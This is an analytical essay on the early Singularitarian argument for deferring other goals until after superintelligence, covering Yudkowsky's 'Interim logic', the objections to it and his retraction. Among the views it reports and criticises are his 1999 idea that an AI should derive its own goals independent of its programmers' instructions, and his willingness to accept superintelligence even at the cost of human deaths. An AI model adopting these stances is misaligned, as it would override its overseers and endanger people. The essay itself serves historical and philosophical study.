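# Deferring other goals until after a Singularity: the argument and its objections

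## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Some people expect technology to produce minds smarter than human ones, an event they call the Singularity. Some of them have argued that bringing it about safely should come before every other aim. On this view, people should work now on aims that help to reach the Singularity and leave the rest until afterwards, when they will have far more time and ability to pursue them. The argument developed mostly in pieces, on mailing lists and in long web documents, from the mid-1990s to 2001.

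Suppose a woman has some savings and free evenings. She could pay for a clinic in a district that has none, learn the cello, which she has always wanted to do, or give the money and the evenings to work on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A believer in the argument would tell her to choose the last. The believer would say that the cello can wait, since she may have centuries to practise, and that a superintelligence would do more about disease than any clinic. Real donors wondered about something close to this choice. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by an organisation that evaluates charities, mentions that people had asked several times what a donation to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was worth.

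### The early Singularitarians

The people who argued this way around 2000 called themselves Singularitarians. Their movement grew out of transhumanism, which advocates using technology to take human beings past their present biological limits, and in particular out of the Extropians, a mailing-list community with strong libertarian leanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of what they read. An older definition of "Singularitarian" had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) reserved the word for someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works to bring it about. He graded the work: helping when a chance turned up counted as 25 per cent, looking for chances as 50, and planning and creating them as 80. A person who wanted a private Singularity that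 left everyone else behind did not qualify. The Singularity Institute dates from July 2000, and Gordon Worley edited the group's undated *Singularitarian FAQ*. Yudkowsky has since written on his website that he considers everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", so the documents are good evidence of the argument at the time but poor evidence of his current views.

### What "Singularity" means

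In this argument, "the Singularity" means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that its advocates expect to follow. This definition contains two older ideas.

One comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that humans can try out "what ifs" in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. They would also presumably create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge called this event the Singularity because past that point the models people now use have to be thrown out and "a new reality rules". His Singularity is mainly a limit on prediction, though he did say he would be surprised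 if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, he put the point more mildly, saying that progress from superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

The other idea is an older one, a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a proviso that Vinge quotes in full. Good made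 no claim here about what humans can foresee. His term is the one researchers have kept. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for instance, sorts explosions by whether AI has to improve only software, software and chip technology, or both of those and chip production.

In a looser usage, "Singularity" refers to the general acceleration of technology. Yudkowsky (2007) calls this usage "Accelerating Change", and the Alignment Forum's entry on the term links it to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Worley starts from this sense and takes it to the limit, where technology progresses "infinitely fast". He imagines an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. If the first round takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the infinite series adds up to two years. The sum is correct, but the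 example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought and that no physical limit stops the speedup.

Yudkowsky thought that these differences should matter little in practice. He wrote that someone who expected only an economic boom that ended poverty should arrive at about the same "rational distribution of efforts" as someone who thought the aftermath wholly unpredictable. But the differences do seem to matter for deferral. A person who takes Vinge's limit strictly cannot promise the woman that she will still want to play the cello afterwards, or even that she will still exist. Good's explosion supports the argument better, because it gives a reason to expect enormous ability afterwards. But the machine would have that ability, and whether it would use it for her depends on the proviso.

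### Final goals, subgoals and dominant goals

A final goal, or "supergoal" in the older texts, is something a person wants for its own sake. A subgoal is something she wants only because it helps her reach another goal. Suppose a student two months away from her bar examination wants to practise law for its own sake. Passing the examination is a subgoal, and she would stop studying if the state began to admit lawyers without it. For these two months it is also her dominant goal, which means that it decides her choice whenever it conflicts with other goals. She misses a wedding that falls on a study weekend, and she puts off learning to drive. She still sees friends on evenings when she is too tired to study, because nothing conflicts then, and she sleeps eight hours because sleep helps her pass.

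As the example shows, a dominant goal need not be a final one. By 1998 Yudkowsky had tried to derive the Singularity as his top goal without assuming any initial values, but his *Principles* accepted Singularitarians who saw it only as a means to a greater end. It calls the Singularity a "major goal", one that can prompt new plans and subgoals. This is much weaker than the dominant goal that the argument for deferral requires, since a person could meet the definition of a Singularitarian and still practise the cello every night.

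The student also has two advantages over the woman with the savings. She knows when her examination is and that driving schools will be open the week after.

### Deferring, abandoning, delegating and delaying

Deferral means putting off a goal with the intention of pursuing it later. The woman defers her goal if she leaves her cello in its case until after the Singularity and means to play it then, but she abandons it if she sells the cello because she expects the new world to make music lessons pointless. Worley covers both abandonment and deferral in a parenthesis, where he writes that Singularitarians work only on the technologies that lead to the Singularity and let other advances "either become moot post Singularity or wait for rapid development post Singularity".

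A person can also delegate a goal to someone else, with no plan to take it up again later. In April 2001 a member of the Extropians list who signed as Zero Powers wrote that the best hope against religious hatred, world hunger, poverty and incurable disease was a good dose of friendly superintelligent AI. Delegation suits the clinic fairly well, since patients care more about getting better than about who treats them. It does not suit the cello, because a machine that plays beautifully does not make her a cellist. Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Singurapture*, doubted that it suited even the public problems. He answered that most of them were not intractable with the means of the day, and asked how a superintelligence was supposed to make religious fanatics nicer.

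Delaying the Singularity is nearly the opposite of deferring other goals until after it, since delay doesn't require anyone to put off other goals. A person could still do both, and the woman might put her cello aside to spend her evenings campaigning for slower and more careful AI research. The early Singularitarians mostly rejected delay. Yudkowsky argued that it would leave humanity's basic options unchanged while condemning many living people to die of old age, and that the coercion it required would drive the work into secret, probably to rogue states or terrorists. Worley wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", as though the two aims never conflicted. Tim Freeman saw that they might, and said in an exchange that Yudkowsky (1996) copied to the Extropians list as *Interim purpose* that the aim should be to maximize the probability of reaching the Singularity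 rather than to reach it as early as possible. Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most probable one. The argument for deferral does not depend on which of them was right.

### The five premises

The early documents supply the parts of the argument in different places. The order and wording below are a reconstruction.

1. The Singularity outweighs other goals, or is the best means of reaching them.
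2. Effort now changes whether the Singularity happens, or how it happens.
3. People can pursue their other goals afterwards.
4. The time available afterwards is so long that waiting costs little.
5. Effort that goes to other goals now is lost to the Singularity.

Conclusion: other goals should wait, unless pursuing them serves the Singularity.

Premise 1 joins two claims. Freeman made the first when he called the human suffering between now and the Singularity "small in the grand scheme of things", and insignificant beside the suffering or lost experience in any future without one. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, went further and held that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. The second claim is about means. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky notes that 150,000 people die every day, lists poverty, torture, illiteracy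 and much else, and says that he is working to stop all of it for good. On that reading, he and the clinic's donor want the same thing but differ over method.

It also matters whose good counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, here mainly those now alive. This view is enough to support Yudkowsky's wish to keep his four grandparents alive until the Singularity. An impersonal view also counts the good of people who may or may not come to exist. Freeman's "lost experience" probably has to include the experience of those possible people to far outweigh everything else.

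Lyle Burkhead challenged premise 2 on the Extropians list in 1999, asking why anyone should spend time and money on the Singularity if it was going to happen anyway. Dan Clemmensen (1999) replied in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians* that the Singularity was inevitable but its timing was not. He thought humanity was very likely in a race between the Singularity and some cataclysm such as a war, a plague or a comet. Such cataclysms are existential risks when they threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Clemmensen added that if people could influence whether the Singularity went well, doing so would be "the last and most important job for humanity", though he doubted that they could.

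Even if the answer to Clemmensen's question is yes, that doesn't settle the woman's case, because humanity might have influence without her evenings making any difference. A Singularitarian's best reply was that very few people were doing the work. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010, and preferably 2005, as the target date for a self-improving AI, so that it would arrive before destructive nanotechnology. It expected the proposed institute to start with one or two full-time developers. An extra donor could plausibly matter to a project of that size, if the project had a chance of succeeding.

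Worley states premise 3 almost verbatim, writing that "not everything need be done today", since people can do it better after the Singularity. "Not everything" is a sensible qualification because some goals expire, meaning that nobody can reach them after a certain time. Clemmensen pointed out that the Singularity won't do much for people who die before it, and concluded that it should come sooner. The premise also holds only if the Singularity goes well. Worley thought the chance of its going wrong was high when he wrote, but he expected it to fall.

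Nobody quoted so far states premise 4 outright. Yudkowsky hoped for lives that would last forever, "not for a billion years", and Worley thought people would be able to live as long as they liked. The conclusion that little is lost by waiting is a reconstruction from these views. It depends on the time horizon, which is how far into the future one counts the results of a choice. A ten-year wait is a large part of a career but a negligible part of a million years. The Singularitarians also expected the wait to be short. Worley reports that their forecasts all fell between the present and about 2030.

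Premise 5 is ordinary opportunity cost. It too is mostly implicit, in Worley's remark about working only on the relevant technologies and Yudkowsky's remark that the tasks would go faster with people working on them full-time. It holds well for money but less well for time, since a person who gives up all music and company may not get more work done. The exception in the conclusion allows much of normal life. For example, Freeman thought that ordinary success in business had become more important because the money for research would have to come from there, and Yudkowsky agreed.

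Which premises the argument needs depends on why the Singularity matters. If it simply outweighs everything else, premises 1, 2 and 5 are enough to settle where the woman's money should go. Premises 3 and 4 add only that she is postponing the cello and the clinic rather than sacrificing them. Without those two premises, the advice is the same but much harder to accept. If the Singularity matters only as a means to her other goals, premise 3 becomes indispensable, because a Singularity that comes too late for those goals cannot help her achieve them.

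The main objection is that people and animals who are suffering now, and who will die before any Singularity, cannot wait for it. An argument that the woman should pass over the clinic therefore seems to permit neglecting them on the basis of a forecast.

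## How the Singularity came to be treated as the dominant goal

Whether the woman should pass over the clinic depends first on premise 1, that the Singularity outweighs other goals or is the best means of reaching them. In 1998 Yudkowsky tried to prove a very strong version of this premise, that even a person who began with no values would have reason to want superintelligence. He gave up the proof within a few years. Without it, premise 1 has to rest on weaker claims that apply quite differently to the cello and the clinic.

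### A goal that assumes nothing

Yudkowsky stated the goal before he set out the argument for it. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* a web page containing an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. A month later he explained that the meaning was "interim" because he had been unable to work out the meaning of life, and had substituted the instruction to find it through the Singularity. He expected superintelligences, which he called Powers, to find the same reasoning valid and so to be ethical. If human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it. If they had none, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. In his FAQ on the meaning of life, he put the same idea more hopefully: "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them."

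By December 1998 Yudkowsky was calling the Singularity his "root supergoal" and challenging anyone to find a shorter chain of logic that didn't assume its conclusion. He wanted to rely on logic because he distrusted the goals people are born with. He wrote that these goals date from hunter-gatherer tribes and serve evolution's ends rather than ours, so even a person who puts survival first is only embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". Paul Hughes (1998), in *Singularity of another kind*, quoted this passage and answered that "pure logic" comes out of the same evolved brain and is just as arbitrary. Taken strictly, that reply would also discredit arithmetic. Hughes made a stronger case when he added that more speed and complexity need not make an entity wiser, and that he would rather keep his existence than lose it to an intelligence that was only arguably greater.

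### The Interim logic

Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member of the list, asked what the chain of logic was. Yudkowsky (1998) answered with three steps, which he called "the actual Interim logic".

Step 1 starts with no supergoals and no initial values, so the cello, the clinic and the woman's own survival have no value at this point.

Step 2 is to ask whether anything has value. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of exactly zero. Nobody knows how probable the first possibility is, so call its probability p. Let V(A) and V(B) be the values that two choices, A and B, would have if something did matter. If nothing matters, both choices are worth zero. The expected advantage of A over B is then

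p × [V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − p) × [0 − 0] = p × [V(A) − V(B)].

(The notation is a reconstruction, since Yudkowsky put the point mostly in words.) The worlds where nothing matters don't affect the choice. If the woman thinks there is one chance in a hundred that anything matters, the advantage of A shrinks to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, but A is still the better choice. She should therefore choose as if she were certain that something mattered. Yudkowsky said this shows only that people can act as if something has value, not that anything does. At the end of step 2, they have a goal with some value but don't yet know what that goal is.

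Step 3 connects this unknown goal to something a person can work on. It relies on two claims about the world that Yudkowsky called very probable but too complex to justify in a post: that superintelligence is the best way to find out what the unknown values are, and that a superintelligence will try to assign the correct values to goals and then choose by them. It follows that superintelligence is a subgoal with positive value.

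In the derivation, the final goal is the unknown one, not the Singularity, despite the phrase "root supergoal". Superintelligence dominates only because the derivation starts from a blank slate, so no other goal has any value of its own to weigh against it. Playing the cello has value only if an hour of practice makes the woman a better programmer the next morning.

Yudkowsky stated two further assumptions separately. One was that moral questions have real answers, which are unique, the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. The other was that nobody yet knows these answers. He expected the true morality to be as strange as quantum physics. He said that neither assumption was part of the Singularity logic itself, and that people needed them only to debate morality rationally.

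Yudkowsky also thought that a machine would go through the same reasoning. In February 1999 he told Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, that a goal system with a blank slate would produce goals of its own. If a machine had learned the general rule that thinking about a goal is a useful step towards it, the mere possibility of some goal G would give it the task of thinking about G. Even if its programmers had told it to make humans happy, it would work out an independent value for that instruction, "probably but not necessarily positive". Yudkowsky preferred that programmers leave such instructions out, because he worried that an AI might go insane if the goals they had imposed conflicted with the ones it had reasoned its way to.

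### Testing the steps

The cancelling in step 2 is correct arithmetic, and Yudkowsky relied on it. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless and said he didn't worry about it, because it cancelled out of any calculation of where to put effort. But the cancelling only helps if the two possibilities cover everything. Dan Fabulich objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) that they do not, because some goals may have value to one agent and to nobody else.

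A numerical example shows how much this damages the argument. Let p be the probability that there is objective value, and q the probability that there is none but the woman's own wants still give her reasons. Suppose superintelligence beats the clinic by 10 units in the first case, and the clinic beats superintelligence by 5 in the second. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.2, the clinic wins by 3 to 2. If p rises to 0.4, superintelligence wins by 4 to 3. The choice now depends on the unknown p, so step 2 loses its whole appeal, which was that p dropped out. The example also assumes a common unit for objective value and for what she merely wants, and it's hard to see how anyone would fix one.

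Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich that he had by then separated the Interim system from objective morality. He said the AI only had to assume that one option in a choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This may rescue the account of how a machine could get started, but it doesn't support the argument as advice to people, since the woman has no obvious reason to care what is most correct to an AI.

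His defence of objective morality has a similar weakness. He argued that if objective morality does not exist, he may do whatever he wants, and he wants to behave as if it does. That may be a good reason for him, but it starts from something he wants, and step 1 was supposed to have removed all his wants.

A second gap lies between "nonzero" and "positive". Dubrovsky asked why the unknown value should not be negative, so that discovering the meaning of life might be bad. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could know whether life was good or bad, but that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out which and act on it. This is partly right, because a person who will use information sensibly can expect to do at least as well with it as without it, whether the news is good or bad. But that assumes that getting the information takes no resources and carries no risk, which is not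 true of building a superintelligence. Bostrom (1999) made the objection precise. If people know absolutely nothing about objective values, then for all they know the search for them has a "horribly negative utility". They can recommend the search only if they already know something about what is valuable.

In the December thread, Bostrom remarked that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Yudkowsky would not grant that he knew this, but he put the probability that such torture was not right at 90 per cent or more. That is a large concession in the woman's case, because if she can be 90 per cent confident about torture, she can presumably be fairly confident that treating sick people is good. The clinic then has an expected value of its own, even before a superintelligence has settled the question.

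There might also be several unknown goals that conflict. Step 2 shows at most that one can act as if at least one goal has value. The claim that there is a single correct answer comes from the assumption about objective morality, which Yudkowsky had kept separate from the logical argument. In *Singularity Analysis* he allowed that there "may be more than one ultimate good", and imagined opposed classes of superintelligences that cancelled out each other's efforts. He considered this very slightly plausible. If it were true, the instruction to build a superintelligence that serves the correct value would be incomplete, because the builders would be choosing a side without knowing it.

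Bostrom's objection about motivation is the most fundamental because it challenges the claim that a superintelligence will act on whatever values it discovers. Yudkowsky (1998), in the same thread, quoted him as saying he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implied being moral. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and Bostrom saw no reason why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but he thought whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was a separate question. In his next reply, Bostrom (1998) accepted that a superintelligence could work out any moral system people have and how they meant it to apply. He concluded that people should build a particular set of values into the machine, which Yudkowsky called "exactly the wrong answer".

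Yudkowsky argued the other side by comparing morality with physics. In August 1999 he wrote that some goals are simply true, and that any rational system will arrive at them just as it will arrive at 186,000 miles a second for the speed of light. The comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would find the moral truth, but not the claim that this truth would motivate it, because an engineer and a saboteur can both know the speed of light and do opposite things with it. In another post, Yudkowsky had defined "objective morality" as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and that motivates superintelligences. This definition includes motivation, but it can't show that such an object exists, or that what moves a superintelligence would be what people mean by "right".

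Yudkowsky conceded in the thread that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". He saw no way to find out except by trying it, though he had just allowed that this might kill everyone. He and Bostrom also disagreed about whether a year's delay for the sake of safety would be worthwhile. Bostrom later generalised his side of the argument about morality into the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

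Bostrom had one more objection, which would apply even if all three steps were sound. He held that a rational agent maximises expected utility according to her present preferences. If someone would rather spend her life on computer games than on a search for objective values, and she has considered the long-term consequences, the games are the rational choice for her. He granted that this might not be very noble. On his view, she already has preferences and would need a reason to set them aside, so the blank slate is not a neutral starting point.

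### What the *Principles* and the *Plan* add

The *Singularitarian Principles* hardly depend on the Interim logic. Yudkowsky was writing for people who wanted the Singularity for different reasons. He accepted those who saw it only as a means, those who thought it merely better than the alternatives, and those who helped out of curiosity. He described them as bound together by "shared ulterior motives". In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write the AI. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each of them is using the others to pursue a personal goal.

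Several of his reasons do not depend on an unknown goal. One is the prospect of endless growth for every human being, which he calls the Apotheosis. Another, which he calls "the survivalist reason", is that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only choose which comes first. Someone with only ordinary concerns, such as her family, could accept this argument.

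But his own ultimate reason, as he calls it, is a milder version of the Interim logic. He believed that everyone he could look back on, including his past selves, would have got the important questions wrong, and that at least one argument as deep as any he knew was still missing. He thought that if humanity is too young to understand the grounds for choosing, nothing is left but the appreciation of intelligence. This version is more attractive because it requires only humility, without anyone having to give up their values first. But humility is also a reason for caution about irreversible steps, and creating a superintelligence would be one of the largest.

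The *Principles* also limits what the goal can justify. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a short, planet-wide war, but he opposed any attempt to hold back its development, even to let AI arrive first. Most of his reasons were practical, but he also argued on ethical grounds that people should not use a good end to excuse bad means, since the end often never arrives or turns out to be worthless to those it was meant to help. Someone who took this seriously would also hesitate to let a hoped-for Singularity override every other claim on her. Yudkowsky did not ask everyone to live as he did. In June 1999 he told the list that the wise choice for a "Specialist" was not necessarily the wise choice for anyone else.

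In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined the goal more exactly as the existence of at least one transhuman (a mind beyond the human level) powerful enough to avert disaster and carry events forward from there. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought most Singularitarians would also count a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure, since they wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible. But his definition of success doesn't cover what happens to people afterwards. The project ends when the AI has improved itself enough to decide what to do next, so the plan still reflects the unknown goal of the Interim logic.

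The *Plan* offers no argument for premise 1. Yudkowsky wrote that he assumed his readers already knew why a Singularity was desirable. He supplied a route, a deadline and an institution, all of which bear on premise 2, the claim that effort now makes a difference. In the *Principles* he discussed the Singularity's desirability, but he asked only that it be a major goal. Neither document explains why everything else should give way to it.

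### Three kinds of dominance

Three separate claims could lead a person to treat the Singularity as their dominant goal. The division below is a reconstruction, and the early writers moved between the claims without saying so.

The most extreme claim, which follows from the Interim logic, is that the Singularity, or the unknown goal behind it, is the sole source of value. Every other goal then becomes a subgoal or is dropped. The woman may still play the cello on Sundays, but she has to regard it as a way to keep herself able to serve the main goal.

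"Deferral" is then the wrong word for what she does with her other goals. Deferring the cello means intending to come back to it, and if the cello has no value of its own, she has no reason to come back unless the superintelligence gives her one. Yudkowsky saw this clearly at the time. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled that he had once wanted to build his own planet, explore the galaxy and walk through his favourite works of science fiction as an uploaded mind. He had lost those dreams, and he was willing to accept that the only reward for his service might be a painful death for himself and the whole human race. In *Singularity Analysis*, he scorned people who expected to still enjoy chocolate after the Singularity. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, a mind's logical goals were certain to displace its arbitrary ones, at least in an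 AI that humans could design. A liking for the cello would presumably be among the arbitrary goals displaced.

Someone could instead claim only that the Singularity matters much more than other goals. On this view, the cello and the clinic are still valuable in themselves, but the Singularity takes priority when they conflict with it. The woman is therefore right to regret putting the cello away. Tim Freeman makes this kind of claim when he remarks that present suffering is small in the grand scheme of things.

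How often she should choose the more heavily weighted goal depends on how much she can do for it. Suppose she thinks the Singularity is worth a million evenings of cello practice. If an evening of her work raises its probability by one in ten million, that evening is worth a tenth of an evening's practice, and she should practise. The Singularity's greater weight therefore makes it dominant only if her work has enough effect, or if she ranks it so high that no amount of anything else can make up for the slightest loss to it. Freeman's remark about scale doesn't establish a ranking that strict.

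The last claim is that superintelligence is the best means to each of her goals. Yudkowsky's list in the *Principles* of the evils he was working to end fits this claim. A superintelligence would cure the patients and give her time to learn the cello, so she serves both goals by working on it. Neither goal outranks the other, and both remain her reasons for doing the work. If she lost interest in the cello, she would have a little less reason to support superintelligence.

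So she has to check the claim separately for each goal. If superintelligence is the best means to nine of her ten goals, she still has to weigh the tenth against it in the ordinary way. A superintelligence that doesn't care about her goals isn't a means to them, so she also has to ask what kind it would be.

Yudkowsky's test case, a "Shiva-Singularity" in which people know that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, separates the claims. Someone who supports superintelligence as the best means to other goals, such as curing the sick or learning the cello, should then stop supporting it. Someone who gives the Singularity greater weight should also stop if she values the long and happy lives that people would lead afterwards, but should continue if she believes that nothing has value except the unknown goal that a superintelligence would discover.

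Yudkowsky leaned towards pursuing the Singularity even if humanity might not survive it. In the *Principles* he wrote that it might still be a goal for all of humanity to share, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. In *Breaker of Dreams* he said that his dedication stayed about the same while the probabilities of the different outcomes, including survival, varied between 0 and 90 per cent. In December 1998, Paul Hughes quoted him as willing to default to the judgement of superintelligence even if he knew that it would result in human deaths. Someone who valued the Singularity as a means to human goals could not be so indifferent to the odds. But Yudkowsky also said that he would not be disappointed if people could grow into Powers slowly, and the *Principles* rank extinction well below the Apotheosis.

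The premise that other goals can wait is hard to reconcile with this attitude. An advocate can't promise the woman her cello lessons and also tell her that the promise has no bearing on whether she should help.

### The retraction

Yudkowsky began to move away from the Interim logic in September 2000, when he wrote that he no longer believed, as he had two years before, that an AI needed no initial goals. He now thought that programmers could give it default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". He had made the same change in himself. While he thought that Interim goals were enough, he wrote, he would have professed no others, but now he had one set of goals in case morality was objective and another in case it was subjective. This amounts to accepting the third possibility that Fabulich had raised eighteen months earlier. Yudkowsky makes the same division in the 2001 revision of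 the *Principles*, where he says that he would choose the Apotheosis if no ultimate good exists.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky later described how the change came about. It had occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. The obvious answer was that nothing is right in a meaningless world, so respecting their preferences would not be right either. But those people would then have a motive to oppose his project and support another one. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who had provided the start-up money for the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret having helped, so he set out to design a fallback morality, which he thought would be a small fix. For the first time he had to think in technical detail about how to put a morality into a machine, and he credits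 the change in his views to that work rather than to his reasons for starting it.

Yudkowsky examined the proof itself in a companion essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He dated it to 1997 and restated it from memory, saying that his old writing was too painful to reread, but the restatement closely matches the posts of 1998. His first criticism is that the argument works just as well if every outcome has a utility of 100, because 100 minus 100 is also zero. Any case in which all the options tie drops out, however valuable they are, so the cancelling had nothing to do with meaninglessness. He had been treating utility as a substance that the world either contains or lacks, when it is only a way of recording which outcomes an agent prefers to which.

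His other main criticism is close to Bostrom's objection about motivation. He had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out, and had assumed, without noticing, that an argument that could compel every possible mind would be what people mean by "right". Even if such an argument existed, he had given no reason to think it would favour anything people value.

He also blamed the proof for keeping him from finding these errors. Once he had shown that the meaningless case was not worth considering, he saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously. Because so many lives were at stake and he feared that nanotechnological weapons might come first, he felt he had to go ahead with the best concepts he had. He came to think that this was no excuse, and that nobody should build a superintelligence on an interim understanding. His posts from the time show some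 of this change. By January 2002 Yudkowsky was telling the list that nobody could answer the question about the meaning of life without first understanding how evolution had produced creatures who ask it, and that he had to update the FAQ.

The retraction applies only to the claim that the Singularity is the sole source of value, not to the other two claims. In these essays, Yudkowsky still treats the survival of intelligent life as dependent on creating superintelligence safely. But a person who holds either of the remaining claims starts with goals of her own, and she has to compare them with the Singularity or show that it would serve them.

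In the Interim logic, Yudkowsky also put off the question of what is worth wanting until a superintelligence could answer it. He gave up that plan when he saw that the superintelligence's builders would need at least part of the answer before they switched it on.

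## Which goals can wait and which cannot

The question of what is worth wanting cannot be put off until a superintelligence exists. Premise 3, that people can pursue their other goals after the Singularity, can fail for other goals in the same way or in different ways.

### Why a subgoal need not wait

Final goals rank above subgoals, but that ranking doesn't determine which to pursue first. The law student has to register for her bar examination before she can sit it, even though registering has no value in itself. The same goes for any subgoal of the Singularity. If research on controlling AI makes a good outcome more likely, its being a means to that outcome is a reason to do it now.

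Some subgoals can wait, but others are more urgent than goals pursued for their own sake. A man might want to learn Portuguese only so that he can talk to his wife's grandmother, who is ninety. A superintelligent tutor could perhaps teach him in a week, but the grandmother will probably be dead by the time one exists. A woman who wants to play the cello for its own sake, however, can put it off for years.

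Superintelligence can help only the people who are still alive when it arrives, and it will arrive only if somebody has done the work it depends on. This leaves a gap in the argument that curing disease can wait because it is only a means to human welfare and superintelligence is a better one.

### Four tests

Four questions are more useful for deciding whether a goal can wait than how it ranks against other goals. Different writers rely on different questions, and the combined list is this report's reconstruction.

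1. Does the goal expire?
2. Will it be easier later?
3. Does it help the transition to superintelligence go well?
4. Does its value lie in who does it, or when?

Deferring a goal that expires amounts to giving it up, and a goal that helps the transition has to come before it. A person can't delegate something whose value depends on her doing it herself, but she may still be able to defer it, as with the cello. When the value depends on timing, as with feeding a hungry baby, she can't defer it, though somebody else may be able to do it for her.

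Only greater ease later is a reason to wait, and it isn't enough by itself. Say that work done now would reach a goal in year t₁, and that better tools would reach it anyway in year t₂. The work done now gains the years in between. If having reached the goal is worth b per year, the gain is

b × (t₂ − t₁).

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and today's researchers would find a cure in 2040. If an AI would otherwise find one in 2045, today's research saves 500,000 lives. If the AI would find it in 2041, the research saves 100,000 lives, and if the AI would find it in 2039, it saves none. Human effort might also bring forward a theorem with no applications by five years, and the gain would be knowing it five years sooner. Both goals may get easier to the same degree, but waiting does far more harm in the case of the cure because each year of delay means another 100,000 deaths.

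### The tests applied

The answers below are rough, and several depend on how one describes the goal.

| Goal | Does it expire? | Easier later? | Helps the transition? | Depends on who or when? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem | No, but being first does | Yes | Rarely | On who, if the aim is to understand it |
| Settling a question in ethics | Only if a decision needs the answer | Probably, but hard to check | Sometimes | On who, if people must judge for themselves |
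| Curing a disease | Only for patients who die first | Yes | Rarely | On when |
| Saving a species | Yes | Not after extinction, unless someone keeps samples | Rarely | On when |
| Relieving a dying patient | Yes | Not for this patient | No | On when, and partly on who |
| Ending factory farming | Only for the animals who die first | Perhaps | Perhaps | On when |
| Raising a child | Yes, for a living child | Not for this child | Rarely | On both |

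Nothing in the dying patient's row favours waiting. A Singularitarian who declines to help him cannot honestly say that his relief is only postponed, and so has to rely on premise 1, that the Singularity matters more.

Curing a disease is less clear because the phrase covers two goals, ending the disease and saving the people who have it now. A cure found in 2045 could still end the disease, but it wouldn't help a patient who died in 2044. Similarly, a country could abolish factory farming in 2050 instead of 2030, but that wouldn't help a hen who lived and died in a cage in 2035. A goal such as ending disease therefore looks much easier to postpone when it is stated in general terms than when it is stated with particular patients in mind. The tests can show who loses by waiting, but not how strong a moral claim those patients and animals have.

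It is also uncertain whether factory farming will be easier to end after a Singularity. Better technology might produce cheap substitutes for meat, but it might also make caged hens cheaper to keep. People usually want cures for diseases, but a superintelligence that served their existing tastes would have no particular reason to choose the meat substitutes.

With an endangered species, people can sometimes do the urgent part now and leave the rest for later. They could freeze tissue from a rare parrot, for example, and hope that later biologists can bring the bird back. This is much cheaper than protecting a forest, but nobody knows whether reviving the bird would work, and the frozen cells don't preserve the forest or anything that young parrots learn from their parents.

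A couple who would like a child someday can wait if they trust future medicine to keep them fertile, though it may not. Once they have a three-year-old, they can't put off raising her. They can't delegate it entirely either, since part of what they want is to raise her themselves.

### Philosophy with a deadline

Premise 3 best fits the goals of proving theorems and answering the less practical questions of philosophy. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued for leaving some of this work to more capable successors. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length and defends most of it in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014).

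Bostrom begins with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. He treats a discovery as an act that makes information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. The discovery's value is then the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself. Having a solution slightly sooner can be immensely valuable, but Bostrom thinks this is more plausible when people use the solution at once, either in a practical task or as a foundation for further theory that is itself important and urgent. If others would soon have solved the problem anyway, a medallist may have shown great skill but done little for the world.

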